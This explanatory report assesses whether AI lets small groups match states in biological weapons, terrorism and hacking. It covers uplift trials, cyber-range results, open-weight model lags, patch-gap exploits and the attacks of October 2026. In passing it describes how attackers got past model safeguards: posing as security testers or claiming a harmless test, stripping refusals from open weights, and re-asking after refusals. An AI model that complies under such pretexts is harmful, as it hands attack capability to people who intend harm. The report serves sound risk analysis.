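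A lead held by the strongest states also does little to protect people who live under weak ones. According to Global Terrorism Index figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite, about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. Attacks there are roughly five or six times as deadly as in peaceful countries. Most of these attacks are conventional, so the figures are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophic one is, but they show that the world's total defensive capacity is a poor guide to how safe a particular place is.

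The same is true of software. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools to defend themselves. By June 2026, Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Glasswing's partners maintain code that many other organisations rely on, so those organisations benefit too, but only if they install the patches.

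## 2024 to 2026: tests of whether AI helps a few people make biological weapons

### Ability without motive, and motive without ability

Amodei worries more about biology than about hacking, where he sees at least some hope that defenders can keep up. One reason is that a software company can patch millions of machines overnight, whereas an infectious disease spreads by itself while governments are still organising tests and vaccines.

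Amodei argued in January 2026 that mass killing requires both ability and motive, which seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a stable character and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will raise the loner to the virologist's level of ability without giving him the virologist's reasons to refrain. He worries less about a model supplying facts than about it acting like technical support, guiding an ordinary person through a process lasting weeks or months and helping whenever a step fails.

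The table below shows how this could change the number of successful attacks. All its figures are invented.

| Group | People | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.0005 |
| Everyone else, without AI | 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| Everyone else, if AI multiplies their chance by 1.4 | 100 million | 100 | 1.4 in a million | 0.00014 |
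| Everyone else, if AI raises their chance to 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

The specialists in this example are a tenth as likely to try as other people, but without AI they still account for most of the danger, at one attack in 2,000 years. In the last row there is an attack every ten years on average, even though a novice's chance of success is 500 times lower than a specialist's. A small improvement on a negligible chance makes almost no difference, so novices' chance of success without AI matters as well as how much AI helps them.

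The likelihood that someone would attempt an attack is the hardest part to estimate. Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that people who could use such help may not want it, though he has rarely heard this raised. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, takes months of patient work, and lacks the military glamour that many violent people look for. He replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 are willing to prepare for a long time, and that a single case would be enough. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

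This reply applies better to organised terrorists than to loners. But a patient organisation could already look for skilled members, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so AI changes less for it than for a loner.

The argument also assumes that lack of skill holds back most would-be attackers, and that a model can supply that skill. Researchers have been able to test the second assumption.

### Tests on paper and on screen

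In the first experiments, people wrote plans for biological attacks. A 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organisation RAND had 36 participants, including novices, students and experts. Those with a language model did about as well as those with only the internet. One of the two models raised scores slightly and the other lowered them. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

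OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant, so the study was an early hint that experts benefit more than students but did not establish it. GPT-4 is now so far behind the best models that both studies are mainly of historical interest.

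According to Amodei, sceptics have narrowed their objections as models improved. In 2023 they said Google already offered everything a model could provide. Later they said models provided theory but could not help someone carry out the whole process. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers about biology.

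Independent researchers have since found larger gains on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. Participants answered difficult biology questions or solved longer problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

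Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though this may overstate their advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

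These effects are large, but the study's participants did no laboratory work. A model's correct answer about a failed experiment helps only someone who can describe the failure correctly and carry out the advice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the test in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to one of two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

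The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus suitable for a teaching exercise. Together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to use. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

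Very few participants finished. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. The forecasters expected both groups of participants to do much better, and AI to more than double the success rate.

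| Share completing the core sequence | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between four people and five is not evidence that AI made things worse. Results on the individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. The AI group succeeded in growing cells more often than the other group (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

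Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling. They put the probability that AI helped at least a little at about 86%.

The participants' conversations with the AI models suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to choose, and a novice could not easily tell. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like. Over the eight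 weeks, belief that AI was helpful for the work fell among participants who had it and rose among those who did not.

Hong and colleagues' trial did not detect an effect, but it may have missed one. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore compatible with the lower end of Amodei's estimate that models doubled or tripled the likelihood of success. For a typical laboratory task, it makes the upper end look unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. It is also strong evidence that a high score on a biology test does not translate directly into success in the laboratory. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical questions in their own specialities.

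The result is weaker evidence about a real plot. The trial was easier than reality in several ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which a small group would have to acquire without attracting attention. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, use AI more skilfully and choose a better model than those in the trial, which are all now more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

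The internet-only group's results also bear on the old argument about tacit knowledge. More than half the group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. The next two tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. Five of the group's 76 members completed the core sequence using only a laboratory and the internet. On the threshold reading, this baseline deserves as much attention as the effect of AI.

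The trial also offers a little evidence about persistence. Although participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, 25 of the 153 gave up early or missed too many sessions. These students are a poor guide to how a fanatic would behave, but the disturbed loner Amodei describes would have to keep going for at least as long, unpaid and in secret.

GovAI recommends a new trial about every six months, because long studies fit poorly with AI companies' release schedules. It thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, not funding them. It also wants researchers to start designing trials with experts, which would be considerably harder.

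### Known weapons, new weapons and experts

Most of these experiments test whether AI helps novices reproduce what experts can already do. Anthropic calls this danger the production of "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and gives it its own section in its risk assessment. It uses a separate threshold for help with novel weapons.

Who could benefit from AI depends on whether the weapon is known or new. Someone with basic training who wanted to reproduce a known weapon might mostly need instructions and help with mistakes. Creating a new one would require a team to do original research, and an AI model would have to be good enough to contribute to scientists' work. Few people could do this even with such help, but a new weapon might be more dangerous because defenders would not have prepared for it.

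Safeguards also work better against known weapons than against new ones. A developer can train a filter to recognise a list of dangerous subjects, but the list can't include something that nobody has made yet, and early research on a new toxin may look just like research on a new medicine.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. By June, Anthropic was also worried about more capable users, writing in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Both judgements can be true if the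 model can speed up work that a skilled team already understands but cannot reliably lead that team to something new.

Some evidence suggests that trained scientists now benefit from AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI models scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a significant difference. None of the plans was fully viable. Like the experiments of 2024, this was a test on paper, and Anthropic ran it on its own products.

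AI can also improve experimental work in a laboratory that is already running. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Improving one procedure this much does not make a whole project 79 times as fast, and it helps only people who can carry out the procedure.

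*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers worried about extinction should pay more attention to experts than to novices, because experts will reach dangerous capabilities first. By the time a novice can complete the whole process, an expert might for years have been able to do something much worse. A trial that finds no benefit for novices could therefore be falsely reassuring.

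If experts gain the most, AI may favour states, which can hire hundreds of specialists and give them secure laboratories. This would count against the claim that AI empowers small groups as much as states, if that claim means that both gain equally. The evidence is less clear when gains are compared as ratios. Zhang and colleagues' novices improved about fourfold on their tests, while the biologists with doctorates improved about 1.7-fold on theirs. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but novices may be catching up on written tests while experts are still much further ahead in the laboratory.

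But many experts work for universities and companies rather than states, and a handful of them could form a dangerous small group without needing AI to teach them basic technique. Whether this is a serious risk depends on the first half of Amodei's argument, that people with such careers rarely want to kill at random. AI could make the few exceptions more dangerous even if it did not give untrained people the ability to make these weapons.

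### What Anthropic found on its own servers

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The report covered activity Anthropic had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

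The users in all five cases were working scientists, not lone amateurs, and most of the research had links to state institutions or state funding. Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. In several cases it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. Much of the research could also have led to vaccines or drugs. The cases show that scientists with links to states want to use American models for sensitive work, but not that anyone used Claude to make a weapon.

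How much Claude helped varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but the safety filters confined the sensitive work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly provided clerical help with data, planning and study design. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a user in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters did not block this request, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They hardly interfered in the two cases about toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these cases involved new research with a medical purpose.

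Anthropic could find all this because the models ran on its servers. Its investigators could read the drafts and connect requests that looked harmless on their own. In one case they saw a scientist ask Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic passed some of its findings to governments and other AI companies. If the same scientists had downloaded an open model, no company would have had any of this information.

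Hosting gave Anthropic only partial control. After one set of bans, the operators regained access within days, and their customers could use another company's model for requests that Claude refused. A ban might stop a single person with one account, but it may do little more than slow down an organisation with money and technical staff. Hosted access gives states this advantage over small groups.

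The cases are limited evidence about who is dangerous, because Anthropic chose the most notable examples, and an amateur who openly asks for a weapon and gets a refusal would not be one of them. Anthropic suggests that people who state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, since capable ones hide it. It concludes that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have verified. Verifying users would also suit Anthropic's business, which sells access to models on its own servers, but the two toxin cases do show how hard it is to judge a request without knowing who is making it.

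Amodei says filters account for nearly 5% of the cost of producing answers with some models. He worries that companies could remove them to save money, since the victims of an attack would bear most of the harm. He supports laws on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but only as an addition to filters on AI models.

### Terrorism without a laboratory

Most terrorists use guns, vehicles and homemade bombs, and developers have tested their models much less thoroughly for help with these. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports the first results of a benchmark meant to fill this gap. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet and paid for the benchmark with its own money.

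A test described in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity to 27 leading models. Each prompt was a single question, with no attempt to overcome a model's safeguards over a long conversation. About a third of the responses gave help that an attacker could use. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* reports that open models whose safeguards had been removed complied with almost every request.

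Hadley distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much it can help, from its safeguards, which determine how much of that help a user gets. For open models, capability is what matters, since users can probably remove the safeguards from any of them. He recommends that developers test how well a model's refusals survive modification before publishing it, and that companies running open models for customers also have safety obligations.

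Unlike the laboratory trial, the benchmark measures "uplift" by judging the content of an answer. It does not compare people who have that answer with people who have a search engine, so it cannot show how many more attacks would succeed. Uplift in a third of responses also does not mean that a third of plots would benefit, because an attacker can try again or switch to a model that refuses less often. The result is good evidence that many models' refusals are unreliable. It is consistent with the view of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the overall effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

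A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks a similar priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts. It argues that this is partly in the companies' own interest, because a major AI-assisted attack could lead to hasty and severe regulation. Anthropic has recently added filters for powerful explosives and weapons development. Its September disclosure includes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets. The filters blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. It already had the hardware and knew how to work with it, so Claude replaced one scarce kind of labour in an existing weapons programme.

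On 15 October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, in which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. This is more useful than a general warning, because investigators could compare a real attack with what the researchers expected and see which of the suspected mistakes mattered. But the predictions cover how the first attack will happen and do not estimate how likely one is, so years without an attack would not refute them.

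## November 2025 to late 2026: AI-assisted hacking by states, criminals and individuals

### Espionage with a hosted model

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack in which AI agents did almost all the work. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The agents scouted the targets, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and extracted data. *AI Roundup 144*, a newsletter that relayed Anthropic's findings, puts AI's share of the operation at 80–90%, with people making only four to six critical decisions.

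Anthropic reported that only a small number of the 30 attempted break-ins succeeded, though some coverage implied that all of them had. It also said that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a security company that was testing defences. Because Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, the company could see the operation and close the accounts.

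If AI does 80% of the work, the same staff can run five times as many operations, and at 90% ten times as many. The multiplier is the same for a state team of 50 and a gang of two, so by itself it doesn't change the ratio between them, though the state gains far more in absolute terms. But the gang can now attempt what used to take 10 or 20 people, which brings it closer to being able to cause any given level of harm. This assumes that the gang can do the remaining 10–20% of the work, which includes choosing worthwhile targets and recognising whether stolen data is genuine. An intelligence service has much more practice at both tasks.

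### Mythos Preview on the 32-step range

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion by itself. It does this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with flaws that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 computers and 32 steps between the first foothold and the goal. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

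Long attacks are hard because one failure can end them. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and cannot retry completes all 32 steps in about 3% of runs. At 95% per step, it completes them in 19% of runs, and at 99%, in 72%. Real models do retry, but the arithmetic helps explain why a modest improvement in reliability can look like a sudden jump in capability.

AISI saw such a jump in April 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gains from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as some of the largest since AISI's testing began. Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, according to SC Media, a security news site. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the 32 steps, The Decoder reports in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

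The ranges had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results are therefore good evidence about a neglected network and much weaker evidence about a bank with a competent security team.

Defenders were using the same model. That spring, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* adds that no human team could have found so many so quickly. Mythos gave Mozilla more skilled labour than the company could have hired, and it would have done the same for an attacker.

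### Measuring the open-weight lag

Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so it mattered how soon an open model would match it. In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests, paired each open model with the earlier closed model whose results it matched, and counted the months between their releases.

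The main test has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and ten runs on the 32-step range.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
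| GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step range | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, better than it fits DeepSeek's model. On the range, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best model at the time.

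On the range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges and many short tasks. But only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, so each one changes a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

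A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in capability. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was four months behind on the short tasks, but Mythos Preview had appeared in the meantime. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

Cost was hardly an obstacle for attackers. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards were also little obstacle. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a short task, AISI asked again.

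### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when Z.ai released it, about level with Opus 4.6 from February and well behind the strongest closed American models.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that other testers, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, were more impressed and put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have trained it on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the accusation.

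Much of the disagreement comes from testing different skills. Semgrep tested models on finding one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user has permission to see something. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, against 37% for the best Claude model in Claude Code. Semgrep's own software, which directs a model to the relevant parts of a program, made a bigger difference, raising GPT-5.5 to 61%. But Drew Dennison, a co-founder of Semgrep, told SC Media in July that no open model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

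ExploitBench tests that second skill on 41 flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model earns points for each stage it reaches between crashing the program and taking control of it.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
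| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | Z.ai |

CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 after GLM-5.2. The figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai, which had an interest in the result and may have used a different set-up. Baptista and Chen reported the figures for Reuters and noted that nobody had independently verified them.

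Anthropic's tests support Z.ai's claim about its own model, although Anthropic also has an interest, since it competes with Z.ai and was warning about the release. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test within four or five months, sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic had expected in June. Mythos 5 was further ahead by then. In a test by Z.ai, it completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130.

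GLM-5.3 also did better than its predecessors on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was about eight months before GLM-5.3, which fits AISI's finding that the gap between open and closed models is wider on long attacks.

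Irregular found that some of the high scores on finding flaws may partly reflect memorisation. It had planted flaws in open-source programs, and code that GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect where someone has altered it. This is much less useful for finding a real, unknown flaw, because the memorised version already contains it. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects comparisons involving either open or closed models.

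GLM-5.3 did find previously unknown flaws in other tests. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Anthropic did this work in isolated test environments.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request stated no malicious purpose. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 produced no refusals. Anthropic also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

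### The patch gap

When a software company fixes a flaw, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw and work out how to attack people who have not yet updated. Security researchers call flaws that already have a fix "N-days", in contrast to zero-days, which the defender does not know about. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and a user installing it.

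This work used to be slow and require rare skills, which gave users some protection. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In 2020 the security company Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more to exploit.

Suppose an attacker has a working exploit E days after the fix becomes visible and a user installs the fix after U days. The user is exposed for U − E days, or not at all if U is smaller than E. The figures below are illustrative.

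| | Exploit ready after 30 days | Exploit ready after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| User who updates on day 19 | Not exposed | 19 days |
| User who updates on day 90 | 60 days | 90 days |

Faster exploits therefore raise the risk most for people who update fairly promptly, because they used to be safe from this kind of attack. Slow updaters were already exposed for months.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI shortens E by giving models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so these fixes were visible for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, which was available to the public with safeguards, built two when the researchers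 switched those safeguards off.

They also tried 21 fixes for Microsoft Windows, whose source code is secret. Mythos Preview developed eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000, while no other model produced any. Microsoft's system for updating companies' computers typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and does not force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update.

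Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without specialised expertise could turn a month's fixes into exploits "in a single afternoon", but their experiments don't quite show this. Experts had prepared the test systems and the material the model worked from. The Firefox exploits attacked one component running outside the browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

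In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI removed some of these limitations by using an open model against the complete browser. It gave GLM-5.3 one version of Firefox and the changes Mozilla had published since. The model developed a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer, and the page worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Each attempt took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's work.

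Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to hack Chrome and failed. A better-defended program can therefore still withstand attacks by a model with a hundred times the budget, though Epoch warned that stronger models might succeed. The attacks on Firefox relied partly on a flaw previously unknown to Mozilla. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release.

Epoch's experiment shows what an attacker with a downloaded model and $1,000 could have attempted that month, if they could also build the testing environment and get people to visit the page. No Firefox user is known to have lost files because of the experiment.

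### PHP and the broken embargo

Security workers began to call October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws and break-ins came to light within a few days. The largest story concerned PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server software outsiders can identify.

Two groups had found a way to take control of servers running PHP. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, identifies them as the company Calif, which worked with OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz, which used Google's models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made it work. The discovery did not depend on open-weight models and, as Mother Jones pointed out, it showed that open models are not the only reason to worry.

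Researchers who find a flaw usually keep the details under embargo until a fix is ready, but in this case technical details leaked first. OpenAI announced the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew far more attention to them. PHP's maintainers said on 20 October that an emergency update was coming and released it on 21 October. The update did not cover older versions that many websites still used, so volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý had to prepare fixes for them.

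Shevlane and Dafoe's case for disclosing software flaws relied on quick fixes and automatic updates. After the PHP leak, no patch was available for some hours, and once one was released, many website owners had to install it themselves.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, saw attempts to use the flaws rise from thousands before the leak to millions, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. These figures don't show how many break-ins succeeded, because one automated program can try a million websites and get into none of them. The clearest harm was disruption. The US National Security Agency told website owners to update immediately or go offline until they could, and several governments in Europe and Canada took sites down.

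Companies also announced fixes for other flaws that week. GitLab, a service where programmers store code, fixed one with the highest possible severity rating. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of which researchers had apparently found with Claude. According to Mother Jones, a graph by Epoch shows that large technology companies and open-source projects now report about 600 critical flaws a month, up from a couple of dozen.

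A count of this kind does not measure damage. Each fix protects the people who install it but also helps attackers target those who haven't. A hospital or small company without enough technical staff to install fixes quickly could therefore become less safe as developers release more of them.

### Who attacked, and with what

The reports of actual attacks are less detailed than those about PHP, and several reached the public through more than one intermediary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter relays a Reuters report and a Microsoft announcement. Mother Jones relays reporting by the news site The Information on attacks in Latin America. The newsletter Big Technology adds what the attackers took there and describes a case in South Korea. The table lists these cases alongside the 2025 espionage campaign.

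| Case | Attacker | AI involved | Reported result | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, disclosed November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude Code | A small number of successful break-ins | Anthropic |
| Several South Korean banks, 2026 | Allegedly one person, aged 26 | A Chinese open-source tool and Claude Code | Break-ins | Big Technology |
| More than 100 companies, reported 19 October 2026 | One cybercriminal | Autonomous AI agents | Break-ins | Reuters |
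| Hundreds of organisations, announced 21 October 2026 | One hacker | A tool called ARTEX | Automated attacks | Microsoft |
| About 400 Latin American financial institutions, reported October 2026 | A group of hackers | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and SpaceX | Stolen passwords and access keys, and backdoors for later use | The Information |

The rows should not be added together. Within two days of each other, Reuters and Microsoft each described one person attacking many organisations, and they may have meant the same person. Microsoft referred to targets, not all of which were necessarily victims. In the South Korean case, the attribution to one person is an allegation.

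Even so, the cases support the view that AI narrows the gap between small groups and states. If the reports are right, individuals now attack more organisations than a state-sponsored group did a year earlier. But this comparison overstates the individuals' relative ability, because a spy service wants particular secrets from organisations that are often well defended. A criminal can try every organisation and steal from the weakest, and AI seems to have made attacks on that scale much easier.

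Claude, a hosted model, appears in three of the five cases. In Latin America the hackers got round some of the models' safeguards by telling the models they were in a harmless test, much as the spies had done in 2025. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models but also sells access to them, so its presence in the list does not prove that anybody ran a downloaded copy. Neither does the Chinese tool in the South Korean case, because an open-source agent can send its requests to a closed model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August, but those agents may also have sent their requests to a closed model.

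Developers can monitor hosted models, so investigators are more likely to learn about misuse of hosted models than of open ones, even if both are equally common. Reported cases therefore don't show that attackers prefer hosted models.

None of these attacks came near the catastrophe threshold. On 1 November Big Technology, which thinks a disaster is likely, noted that hackers had not yet brought down a "cornerstone institution". The attack that most suggested a potential for physical harm disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets in October. Many people suspected the attackers had used AI, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty then used AI to develop working exploits for the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. This shows that attackers could have used AI, and suggests that breaking into such equipment was never very difficult.

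### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on open models, had objected in April to the alarm over Mythos. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that the danger to computer networks was far more tangible than earlier fears about GPT-4 and biology, but argued that nobody outside Anthropic knew enough about the model or the systems it might attack.

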